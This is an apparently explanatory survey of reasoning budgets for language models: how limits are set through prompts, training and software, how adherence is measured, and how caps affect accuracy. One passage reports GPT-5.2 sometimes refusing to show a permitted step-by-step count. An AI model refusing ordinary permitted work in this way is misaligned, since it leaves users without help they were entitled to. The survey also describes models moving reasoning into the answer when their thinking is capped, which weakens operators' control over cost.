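# Externally imposed reasoning budgets and how well AI models keep to them

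## What a reasoning budget is and how keeping to it is measured

A reasoning budget is a limit or target for how much a language model thinks before it answers, set by someone other than the model. It is usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. The tokens it uses for this reasoning are its thinking tokens. Many providers hide these from the user but still charge for them.

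In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked their model how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter, counted two and was about to stop thinking. The researchers' software blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", after which the model counted again and answered three. The counting is all done in thinking tokens, and the answer takes up a line or two at the end. If a limit had ended the thinking after the first count, the model would presumably have answered two.

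Thinking longer is one way of using more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. A system can also produce many answers and take a vote, or search through partial solutions and drop the weak ones. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define a budget broadly enough to cover all of these, as a limit on the total cost of all operations, measured in a declared unit. They also warn against comparing results by a single "budget" figure when the procedures behind it differ. The budgets discussed here mostly limit the length of one line of reasoning.

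### Why anyone limits thinking

Cost is the plainest reason to impose a reasoning budget. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several levels of thinking on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

Delay can matter more than the price of running the model. Sun and colleagues valued the user's waiting time at the average US hourly wage, $33.54. For one model working on command-line tasks, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. *e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the point with the example of an exam, where a model that returns every answer after time has run out is worth less than one that guesses.

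Operators may also impose a budget to make response times more predictable. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) observe in *L1* that some reasoning runs to tens of thousands of tokens when its length is not controlled. An operator who has to promise a response time must plan for those runs as well as for the average one. A budget might also improve safety if a model needs long reasoning to work out a harmful plan, since a cap could keep it from doing so. Later sections examine whether this happens in practice.

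### Three ways to impose a budget

The simplest way to impose a reasoning budget is to state it in the prompt, for example "Think for up to 2048 tokens". Whether the reasoning stays within that limit then depends only on the model's own behaviour.

Developers can also train a model to adjust how long it reasons on request. In length-controlled training, they reward the model for correct answers and for matching the length requested in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 is an example. An effort setting works similarly, but the user usually chooses a level, such as low or high, instead of a number, and the model has learned to think less at lower levels.

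Finally, the software that runs the model can impose a hard limit by cutting the thinking off, whatever the model does. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a typical mechanism. At each step, a language model assigns a score to every token that could come next. A small program counts the thinking tokens, and when the count reaches the limit, it sets every score except that of the end-of-thinking marker to minus infinity. The model then has to produce the marker and write its answer from whatever it has worked out so far. Researchers call this budget forcing. The term also covers the reverse, as in the raspberry example, where the software prolongs the thinking by preventing the model from ending it.

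These methods combine, and a user often cannot tell which one is in use. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used a parameter with the same name to set ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens for four families of models through one commercial gateway. Claude Haiku 4.5 used more tokens as the ceiling rose and never exceeded it. For GPT-5.1, the gateway converted the number into an effort level, and the model averaged 116 to 118 tokens at all three ceilings. Nothing enforced the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and 79% and 52% of their calls, respectively, exceeded the lowest one.

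### What the budget covers

A budget can apply to the thinking alone, to all the output of one request, or to a whole task. Confusing these can produce badly misleading results. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, school mathematics problems with thinking switched on and a cap of 256 tokens on its total output. On average, the model used all 256 tokens on thinking and none on an answer, and it scored 8.4%. This score reflects the cap far more than the model's mathematical ability. A cap on thinking alone leaves room for the answer, which is why Kraishan reserved a fixed number of tokens for the answer on top of each thinking cap.

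A task budget covers all the work done by an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Limiting the thinking within each step does not limit the total for the task, because the agent can take more steps and has to reread its growing history at each one. Sun and colleagues saw this happen with GPT-5.6-luna. On tasks it solved at every setting, the model made an average of 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning switched off, and running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

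### A limit and a price

Behind any budget lies a judgement about how many tokens a question deserves. Let P(n) be the chance that a model answers some question correctly after n thinking tokens. A limit of B tokens poses the problem this way:

maximise P(n), subject to n ≤ B

A price poses it differently:

maximise P(n) − λn

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for each token, measured in correct answers. If λ is 0.0001, the penalty for 10,000 tokens equals the value of one correct answer. *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that the model should stop thinking once the next token would raise its chance of success by less than λ.

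Two hypothetical questions show how much the rules can differ. The chance of success after n tokens is P(n) = 1 − e^(−n/200) on the easy question and P(n) = 1 − e^(−n/2000) on the hard one, so the hard question needs ten times as many tokens to reach any given chance. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the best stopping point for the easy question is 200 × ln 50, or about 782 tokens, which gives a 98% chance of success. For the hard question it is 2,000 × ln 5, or about 3,219 tokens, which gives an 80% chance.

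Replacing the price with a limit of 2,000 tokens per question allows almost exactly the same total. Stopping early earns no reward under this limit, so the best policy uses all 2,000 tokens on both questions. The chance of a correct answer rises by two percentage points on the easy question but drops to 63% on the hard one, so the expected number of correct answers falls from 1.78 to 1.63 out of two.

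The loss comes from applying the limit to each question separately. A shared limit of 4,000 tokens for the pair would divide the tokens the same way the price does, and in constrained optimisation λ is the multiplier for such a limit. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does this calculation for 200 mathematics questions. At any one price, the best budget varies by question. As the price rises, each question's budget, which can be at most 16 units, stays the same or falls until every question gets 1 unit.

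A fixed penalty per token does not always allot more tokens to the harder question, though. Suppose a third question follows P(n) = 1 − e^(−n/20000). Even the first token then raises the chance of success by only 0.00005, half the penalty of 0.0001, so the best number of tokens is zero. Kleinman and colleagues see this as a defect of training with a fixed penalty, since the model learns not to attempt the hardest problems. They find the same defect in training with a fixed limit, where an answer that overruns gets no reward, and add that nobody can choose a sensible number of tokens without knowing in advance how difficult the question is.

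Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that, at any given length, a harder question gains at least as much from further tokens as an easier one. They use this assumption to aid explanation, and their training method does not depend on it. If two questions start with the same chance of success, the assumption cannot hold at every length, because the "harder" one would then always be at least as likely to be solved. The price argument needs only the weaker assumption that the hard question is still gaining at the length where the easy one has levelled off.

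Effort settings look more like penalties on token use than limits, since they fix no number of tokens and let the model use more on one question than on another. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a numerical effort setting that imposes no hard token budget; in training, lower effort brought a stronger penalty on tokens. The three effort modes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) already combine a penalty with a limit. The developers trained each mode with its own length penalty and its own context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once.

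A model trained under a price on tokens may not behave afterwards like a buyer facing that price, and measurements by Sun and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. They conclude that effort behaves "more like a fixed multiplier on computation". On command-line tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, moving from low to extra-high effort multiplied the average cost by 2.51. In the invented example above, the price would have to fall about 350-fold before the easy question took 2.5 times as many tokens. The comparison is loose, because an agent's cost includes rereading its history and real questions do not follow tidy curves. Still, treating an effort setting as a price is an interpretation that may fit some models poorly.

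### Measuring adherence

Adherence is how closely the number of tokens used matches the budget. For a run that uses n tokens with a budget of B, the relative error is (n − B)/B, which is positive when the run goes over budget and negative when it stays under.

Suppose a model has a limit of 1,000 tokens and uses 400, 700, 900, 1,400 and 1,600 tokens in five runs. The relative errors are −60%, −30%, −10%, +40% and +60%. Three common measures summarise these errors as follows.

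| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean error | Average the errors, keeping their signs | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | Average the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs | 40% |
| Share over the limit | Divide the number of runs above 1,000 tokens by the number of all runs | 40% |

The first figure alone would indicate perfect adherence, although none of the five runs used exactly 1,000 tokens and two exceeded the limit. The other two figures are both 40% only by coincidence. If the longest run had used 2,600 tokens instead of 1,600, the mean absolute error would have risen to 60%, but the share of runs over the limit would have stayed at 40%.

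The right measure depends on the reason for the budget. If only the total cost matters, a signed mean error of zero is good enough, because the long and short runs add up to exactly the planned total. That figure is nearly useless for a deadline or a safety cap, where the important measures are the share of runs that exceed the limit and how far they exceed it. In this case, one run exceeds the limit by 40% and the other by 60%.

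How adherence should be measured also depends on whether the budget is a target or a maximum. Aggarwal and Welleck trained one version of their model to hit a requested length exactly and another to stay below it. If the budget is 1,000 tokens, runs of 400 and 1,600 tokens miss an exact target by the same amount. The 400-token run stays within a maximum, but the mean absolute error still counts its 600 unused tokens as error.

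Published results show the same gap between the measures. Aggarwal and Welleck report a mean error of 3.01% for the exact-length version on mathematics, using a formula that averages the lengths before comparing them with the target. The root-mean-square error for the same model and kind of problem is 18.44%, because squaring each error before averaging prevents misses in opposite directions from cancelling. On general-knowledge questions the two figures are 40.54% and 42.61%, so close that most of the misses must have fallen on the same side of the target. The 3.01% figure is therefore a poor guide to the length of any single mathematics answer, though it accurately describes the average.

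Averaging over several budgets can hide even more. Verma asked a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to think for 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and found signed errors of +55%, −6% and −45%. These average just over 1%, even though the tokens used rose only from 397 to 565 as the request quadrupled. Verma avoids this by reporting each budget separately, and for the smaller Qwen3-8B also gives the share of problems that went over budget. When asked for 1,024 tokens, that model used 28% fewer on average but still went over on 15.7% of problems.

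The Control score, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, needs particular care. It is the fraction of evaluation runs whose thinking tokens fall within a set range, usually just below a maximum:

Control = (evaluation runs within the range) ÷ (all evaluation runs)

An evaluation run here is one full pass through a benchmark at one setting. In the main comparison, the benchmark was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems. The score uses the average token count across all questions, so it does not show how many individual answers exceeded the limit. If the five runs in the worked example were five questions in one evaluation, their average of exactly 1,000 tokens would count as a pass.

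The score also depends on which limits the researchers choose to test. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of their model on prompts with token limits, then tested it at five of them:

| Limit in the prompt | Average thinking tokens used | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | no |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | no |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | no |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | yes |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | yes |

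The model kept to two of the five limits, which gives it a Control score of 40%. But it used between 7,000 and 8,300 tokens whatever the prompt asked for, and it passed twice only because two of the limits were above its usual length. It would have scored 100% if all the limits had been generous. Similarly, GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 tokens in Kraishan's experiment, well under each of the three ceilings, and showed no response to any of them. A low rate of overruns is evidence of control only if the limit is below what the model would otherwise use and the model's usage changes with the limit.

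Even within *s1*, the score is not always based on the same test. When the prompt set a number of reasoning steps, the researchers allowed 100 tokens per step and checked the total against that allowance. When it asked only for short or long thinking, they checked whether the model used fewer or more tokens than it did without any instruction. The resulting scores, 60% and 50%, appear in the same column as the 40% for token limits, although the three percentages measure different things.

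Finally, studies differ in which tokens they count. Muennighoff and colleagues count only thinking tokens, while Aggarwal and Welleck count all generated tokens, including the answer. When a provider hides the thinking, outside researchers depend on the token count it reports with each response, as Kraishan did. Verma left gpt-oss-20b out of the comparison because the test software could not count its reasoning tokens directly.

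## Experiments that state the budget in the prompt

To test whether a model keeps to a stated budget, researchers ask for reasoning of a certain length, let the model finish on its own and count the tokens. A run without a length request gives a baseline.

### Asking for a number of tokens or a percentage cut

Verma ran this test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with five random seeds. In the prompt, Verma asked two open models to keep their thinking under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens.

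| Model | Tokens requested | Thinking tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B exceeded the 256-token limit on 82.5% of problems. Verma concludes that a prompted budget is only advisory, and that each model drifts towards a length determined by the problem. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Qwen3-8B's thinking grew by 70% as the limit quadrupled, so the request had some influence, and using 735 tokens when allowed 1,024 complies with the limit. The accuracy differences are within the variation between seeds, so the extra tokens had no measurable benefit on these problems.

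Verma's comparison has no run without a length request, but Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *DART* that Qwen3-8B averaged 1,888 thinking tokens on GSM8K when the prompt did not mention length. The two setups may differ in ways that affect length, but the gap is large enough to suggest that even the 1,024-token request shortened the thinking considerably.

Zhang and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B to cut its thinking by a given percentage, this time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Without this request, the model averaged 4,602 thinking tokens and answered with 94.6% accuracy.

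| Cut requested | Cut obtained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.7% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 30.4% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 37.2% | 95.8% |
| 70% | 34.6% | 94.6% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 95.2% |

Asking for the smallest cut reduced the thinking by more than a quarter, and asking for the largest reduced it by only 14 percentage points more. To cut by a given percentage, however, the model would have to estimate how long its thinking would otherwise have been, so missing the target is weaker evidence of poor instruction-following than missing a fixed token limit.

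The number may hardly matter, and models may respond mostly to the general request for brevity. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to reason "as concisely as possible" on two sets of programming problems, without giving a number. The reasoning shrank by between 0.2% and 50.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B cut only 0.2% on one set but 15.9% on the other. Qwen3-8B cut about 31% on both, close to what Zhang and colleagues got from it by requesting cuts of 10% to 40%. gpt-oss-20b cut the most, roughly half on both sets, although its reasoning was already the shortest of the seven. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 4.9.

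### Tokens, steps, or simply "short"

Models might follow a budget better if it is stated in a coarser unit than tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues compared three kinds of instruction on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). For token limits, they trained the model on 1,000 worked solutions labelled by length. For example, they labelled solutions of between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens with an instruction to think for up to 2,048 tokens. For step limits, they divided the solutions at blank lines and trained the model to write a countdown of the steps remaining. The third kind needed no special training. The researchers added a sentence after the question requesting either a short or a long amount of thinking.

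| Instruction | Slope | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | −24 | 40.0% |
| Step limit | 3 | 36.7% |
| "Short" or "long" | 25 | 36.7% |

The slope is the average change in accuracy as thinking gets longer, taken over every pair of runs. A useful control should have a positive slope. The slope for token limits is −24, but it is negative only because of one pair among the five runs. Those two runs differ by only 50 thinking tokens and one correct answer, which makes the slope between them very steep. Without that pair, the average is positive.

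The step limits also had little effect on how much the model reasoned. It used an average of 123 steps when the limit was 16 and 136 when the limit was 256. Sometimes it counted down to zero and continued into negative numbers. Total thinking came to 7,252 tokens at the smallest limit and 7,551 at the largest.

The "long" instruction produced more thinking than the "short" one on all three benchmarks the researchers tried. On AIME, however, even the short instruction raised the average from 6,109 thinking tokens with no instruction to 8,033. Accuracy on AIME was 50% with no instruction, 30% with the short one and 36.7% with the long one. Adding either instruction seems to have disrupted the model.

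### Very small budgets

An earlier experiment in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that tightening a budget can make a response longer. It gave GPT-4o-mini, which does no separate thinking and so reasons in its visible output, a word problem about the hours someone spends on after-work activities. The model wrote 258 tokens when told only to think step by step, 86 when given a limit of 50 tokens, and 157 when given a limit of 10. All three answers were correct.

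Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity". They saw it again in GPT-4o-mini and a second model, Yi-lightning, when they repeatedly lowered the budget on a sample of college mathematics questions. They attribute this to the model being unable to meet such a tight limit and returning to longer reasoning. Verma's results show no rebound, but 256 tokens is a far looser limit for a school problem than 10 tokens.

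To find a workable budget, Han and colleagues had the model estimate how many tokens each question needed, and then put that estimate in the prompt. They report an average saving of 67% of tokens for a loss of less than 3% in accuracy. The method travelled badly to later reasoning models. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K, average thinking changed as follows:

| Model | No budget | Self-estimated budget |
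|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,253 | 4,295 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,888 | 1,149 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,399 | 94 |

On the harder problems of the 2025 AIME, the largest model's thinking fell from 13,324 tokens to 951 and its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 16.7%. The same prompt more than tripled the thinking of one model and nearly eliminated it in a closely related one. Each model wrote its own estimate, so part of this spread may come from bad estimates rather than poor adherence.

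### Word limits for GPT-5.2

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) tested a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on three problems whose size they could vary. The model had to determine whether a list of bits contains more ones than zeros, whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, and whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links.

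The researchers first proved a lower bound on the reasoning these problems require. In their mathematical model, a language model can use only a fixed amount of information about the preceding text to produce each token. When the reasoning is too short for the size of the input, they can construct two inputs that have different answers but supply the same information at every step. The model then produces the same reasoning and answer for both, so it must get one wrong. The number of tokens needed to solve every case therefore grows at least in proportion to the size of the input, and any fixed budget is too small for large enough inputs.

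In the experiment, GPT-5.2's internal reasoning was switched off and the model was asked to reason in its visible answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. The inputs ranged from 5 to 101 items, with 500 cases at each size. On the number-matching and network problems, the model recovered only part of the accuracy it loses without any reasoning when given 50 or 100 words, and its accuracy fell as the problems grew. With 200 words, its accuracy was near-perfect even at 101 items.

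Those failures are indirect evidence that GPT-5.2 shortened its reasoning. It stayed accurate on both problems when told to think step by step without a limit, so its accuracy should not have dropped if it had ignored the limits. By contrast, the small Qwen3 models in Verma's test overran tight limits and kept their accuracy.

The bit-counting results are harder to use because GPT-5.2 often gave a total straight away and sometimes refused outright to show a step-by-step count. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained or instructed the model not to disclose its internal reasoning. If so, a model can fail to follow an instruction about its reasoning for a reason unrelated to length.

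### Why models miss stated budgets

A single number helps to compare these tests. Suppose that raising the request from B₁ to B₂ changes the average tokens used from n₁ to n₂. The responsiveness r is then:

r = ln(n₂/n₁) ÷ ln(B₂/B₁)

r is 1 if doubling the request doubles the thinking, and 0 if the request has no effect. The table uses the smallest and largest request from each test.

| Model and task | Request | Tokens used | r |
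|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 256 → 1,024 tokens | 433 → 735 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, school mathematics | 256 → 1,024 tokens | 397 → 565 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 460 → 4,142 tokens (cuts of 90% and 10%) | 2,637 → 3,281 | 0.10 |
| s1-32B, AIME, step limits | 16 → 256 steps | 7,252 → 7,551 | 0.01 |
| s1-32B, AIME, token limits | 1,024 → 16,384 tokens | 7,939 → 7,500 | −0.02 |
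| GPT-4o-mini, one word problem | 10 → 50 tokens | 157 → 86 | −0.37 |

Some of the larger limits exceed what the model needed, so a value of 1 is not a reasonable expectation. Still, every value is low, and any explanation has to account for that.

Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the overruns to poor counting. A language model writes one token at a time without a running total, so it may not detect when it has reached 1,024. Their own step experiment is the best evidence that this cannot be the full explanation, because the model wrote down the count as it went and still continued far past zero. Poor counting would also make lengths erratic, but it would not by itself keep the average above 7,000 tokens at every limit from 1,024 to 16,384. The L1 model of Aggarwal and Welleck, described earlier, shows that training can largely overcome the problem, since its average length on mathematics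 came within about 3% of the request. Individual answers missed by much more, so poor counting may still limit precision.

Verma's explanation that the problem sets its own length is partly right. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) observes that reasoning models generally write more on harder problems, and Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's internal reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input. But a problem does not fix one length for a given model. Qwen3-8B did as well on school mathematics with 433 thinking tokens as with 735. Zhang and colleagues also tried Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for very short reasoning steps, which cut the same model's average from 1,888 tokens to 498 with accuracy almost unchanged at 95.6%. A problem does set a minimum length. Models usually work well above it, but GPT-5.2 fell below it with 50 words on a large network.

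The remaining explanation is training. A model that was never rewarded for stopping on time is unlikely to do so, however well it can count. If this is the main cause, rewarding adherence should fix most of the problem, and L1 is good evidence that it does. The failure of s1-32B also fits, because that model only imitated examples labelled by length and was never penalized for overrunning, although 1,000 examples may have been too few. Similarly, Huang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-20b's built-in control over reasoning length might explain why it responds strongly to a request for brevity. But it is only one of seven models, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

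*BudgetThinker* (2025) also found that a model followed limits poorly before budget training and well afterwards, but its method inserts reminders of the remaining budget as the model writes. The improvement could therefore come from the reminders, the training or both. A cleaner test would train one model with and without a reward for adherence, and run each version with and without a visible count. On present evidence, models fail to respond to stated budgets mostly because they weren't rewarded for keeping to them, while poor counting and the amount of reasoning a problem requires limit how closely even a trained model can comply.

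### From school mathematics to frontier models

Small open models are convenient for this work because researchers can count every thinking token. Experiments on them are enough to show that stating a budget in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will keep to it. Verma recommends that operators who need a guaranteed limit enforce it in software.

Accuracy stayed flat in Verma's test because the problems were easy for these models and even the shortest runs left enough room to solve them. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy models would lose by obeying a budget. Harder mathematics leaves less room to shorten the reasoning. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), six recent models averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens when free to reason at length, and enforced caps lowered their accuracy. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, scored 88.0%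 with a cap of 32,000 tokens and 60.2% with a cap of 8,000.

These tests also cannot show how well a frontier model would keep to a budget. If models miss budgets mainly because their training never rewarded compliance, the results may not carry over to a model whose developers did reward it. The closest evidence comes from the GPT-5.2 experiment, but it used artificial puzzles and limited only the reasoning written in the visible answer. A developer may train a model's hidden thinking quite differently, so keeping to a word limit in the answer is weak evidence that the model would keep its thinking to a stated number of tokens.

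## Experiments that cut off or prolong thinking

In budget forcing, software controls how long the model thinks. The software counts the thinking tokens and inserts the end-of-thinking marker if the model reaches the limit before it has finished. To prolong the thinking, the software blocks the marker and adds a word such as "Wait", up to a set number of times.

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, the prompt template already contains the marker that opens the thinking, so the counter has to start with the model's first token. If it started only when the model wrote that marker, it would never count anything. Muennighoff and colleagues optionally add "Final Answer:" after the marker that closes the thinking, so that the model gives its current best answer at once.

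Cutting off thinking exactly at the limit often interrupts a sentence, so NVIDIA's models get a grace period. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes software that closes the thinking at the first line break after the limit, or after 500 more tokens if no line break comes. NVIDIA's product documentation page *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* instead gives a default grace period of 10% of the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the 500-token grace period allows up to 2,500 tokens of thinking and the 10% grace period up to 2,200. With a budget of 500, the 500-token grace period allows up to 1,000, twice the budget. An operator who needs a firm ceiling has to set the budget low enough that the budget plus the grace period stays within it.

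### Prolonging the thinking

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in early 2025, when few researchers outside the large companies could make a model improve by thinking longer. Their model, s1-32B, scored slightly higher on all three of their benchmarks with budget forcing.

| Benchmark | Problems | Without forcing | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% |
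| MATH-500 | 500 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The paper's best-known result, a rise from 50% to 57% on AIME, amounts to only two more problems solved, 17 instead of 15. The researchers prevented the model from ending its thinking two, four and six times. Accuracy had levelled off by six, and they warn that doing this too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

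Later work casts doubt on how general the gain is. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), curves like the one in *s1* rise mostly because tight limits lower accuracy at the short end. Adding "Wait" to prolong thinking sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. On most problems the model repeated the answer it already had, and on some it switched back and forth between answers.

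A small calculation shows why such switching would produce a gain that levels off. Suppose that each "Wait" turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability b, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability a. If the share of right answers is p, the next share is:

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Repeating this moves p towards b/(a + b), wherever it starts. With b = 0.10 and a = 0.05, that level is 67%. After one "Wait", a model that starts at 50% rises to 52.5%, and one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. Later changes are smaller. The word "Wait" doesn't indicate whether the answer was right (in the raspberry example, the first count happened to be wrong), so it raises accuracy only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones.

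*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that accuracy first rose with repeated prolonging, then fell once the thinking passed a certain length. The paper attributes much of the early rise to greater variance in the responses rather than better reasoning. Splitting the same number of tokens among several separate lines of reasoning and taking a majority vote gave steadier gains. This conflicts with *s1*, which concluded that one long line of reasoning makes better use of tokens than many short ones. But *s1* took its vote among answers from the base model, before its reasoning training, so its comparison mixes the effects of training and method. *Does Thinking More always Help?* tested only mid-sized models, and the two methods may compare differently in larger ones.

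### Reasoning that moves into the answer

An exact limit on thinking tokens does not fix the length of the whole response. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied budget forcing to small models that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. With thinking limited to 500 tokens on MATH-500, the full response often ran to about 2,000 tokens or more, which was longer than with a limit of 1,000. The visible solution had grown to roughly three times the length of the thinking. Han and colleagues saw a similar rebound when they stated very small budgets in the prompt. With budget forcing, however, the thinking stayed within its limit, so adherence would be 100% by the Control score, which counts only thinking tokens.

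NVIDIA's developers had the same problem with Nemotron Nano 2, which wrote longer answers to "compensate" for restricted thinking until they added training examples with the reasoning cut short. For a later model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports truncating only 3% of the reasoning examples, at random lengths, and keeping the original answers. The Nemotron Nano 2 tests also check that each response contains just one closing marker, since a second would suggest that the model had kept thinking after the forced stop.

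Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Mid-Think* that a single word can restart the reasoning. Qwen3-8B usually opens its thinking with "Okay". The researchers gave it an empty thinking section, already closed, and in one condition placed "Okay" at the start of the answer.

| How the output begins | MATH-500 | AIME 2022–24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking closed at once | 83.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
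| Thinking closed at once, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 55.3% | 47.3% |
| Normal thinking | 94.6% | 71.6% | 60.9% |

On AIME, that single word recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost by removing the thinking. The number of times the model wrote "wait" across the AIME runs rose from 447 to 19,360, which is about half the count under normal thinking. The model has learned to follow the closing marker with an answer, but it can do the same computation after the marker as before it.

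A cap on thinking limits only the text in the thinking section, so a model that can reason in its answer may lose little. An operator who wants to limit all reasoning has to cap the answer too, which risks cutting it off before it is complete.

### How accuracy changes with the limit

Thinking limits can still lower accuracy considerably. *ThinkBit* (2026), a study of model compression, tested the uncompressed Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, forcing it to answer at several points. The model scored 74.2% after 1,000 thinking tokens, 82.4% after 4,000 and 90.0% after 16,000, compared with 90.2% when left to finish on its own within 32,000. Nearly all the gain from thinking came in the first 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell gradually as the limit was tightened.

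Yang and colleagues instead cut the thinking by proportion. They let Qwen3-14B finish its reasoning on each MATH-500 problem, kept the first 10% to 60% of it, and had the model answer from that part. Accuracy rose steadily with the share kept. This method gives hard problems more tokens than easy ones. It can measure how a budget affects accuracy, but it saves no tokens because the model must finish its reasoning before the cut.

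*Token Budget Saturation* reports that much less thinking is needed. It defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest limit at which a model keeps at least 95% of the accuracy it has with no limit, provided it also does so at every larger limit tested. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with limits from 256 to 4,096 thinking tokens, using 200 problems from each of three sets.

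| Problems | Accuracy without a limit | Minimum sufficient budget | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.0% | 256 | 256 to 512 |
| MATH-500 | 62.5% | 256 | 256 to 4,096 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 59.5% | none found | – |

The researchers conclude that 256 tokens of thinking are enough for routine mathematics, but the MATH-500 result is weak evidence for this. Its confidence interval covers every limit they tested, and the accuracy without a limit, 62.5%, is surprisingly low. Yang and colleagues report that what appears to be the same model scores 86.8% on MATH-500 when it thinks freely and 68.2% when it does not think at all. If those figures carry over, the model could reach 95% of the 62.5% accuracy without any thinking.

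The answers may also have contained much of the reasoning. The forced stop applied only to the thinking, within a total of 10,000 tokens for thinking and answer together, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues saw this kind of model write longer solutions after its thinking was cut early. A minimum sufficient budget of 256 thinking tokens could therefore be the correct software setting but badly understate how much reasoning the problems require.

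Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of coding tasks. They capped each response at 32,000 tokens in total and forced the thinking to end at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000, leaving at least 4,000 tokens for the program.

For most of the models, average accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand thinking tokens and then began to level off. How soon it leveled off depended on the task. The Qwen3 models gained most of the benefit within the first few thousand tokens when predicting the inputs or outputs of short functions. On competitive programming problems, accuracy for several models often kept improving at larger limits. Removing the thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 percentage points on one set of these problems and 30 on another. On simpler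 coding tasks, models often did about as well without thinking.

Results varied as much between models as between tasks. OpenReason-7B, which NVIDIA trained for general reasoning, scored highest on average with a limit of zero.

### Caps that leave no room for the answer

Many of the largest losses come from caps on total output, like the one that left Qwen3-8B no room for an answer in Verma's test. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, with thinking on and off under the same cap.

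| Cap on total output | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| 512 tokens | 56.9% | 93.1% |

With thinking off, the model still wrote out some working in its answer, using about 150 tokens on average. It performed as well with thinking on only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744.

Nie and colleagues split the accuracy under a cap of b tokens into two parts:

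accuracy(b) = F(b) × α_c + (1 − F(b)) × α_t

F(b) is the share of runs that finish within the cap, α_c is the accuracy of those runs and α_t is the accuracy of the runs that the cap cuts off. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of runs finished and 99.0% of them were correct. The other 62.6% scored 31.8%, mainly because the scoring program took the last number in the unfinished text as the answer. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%.

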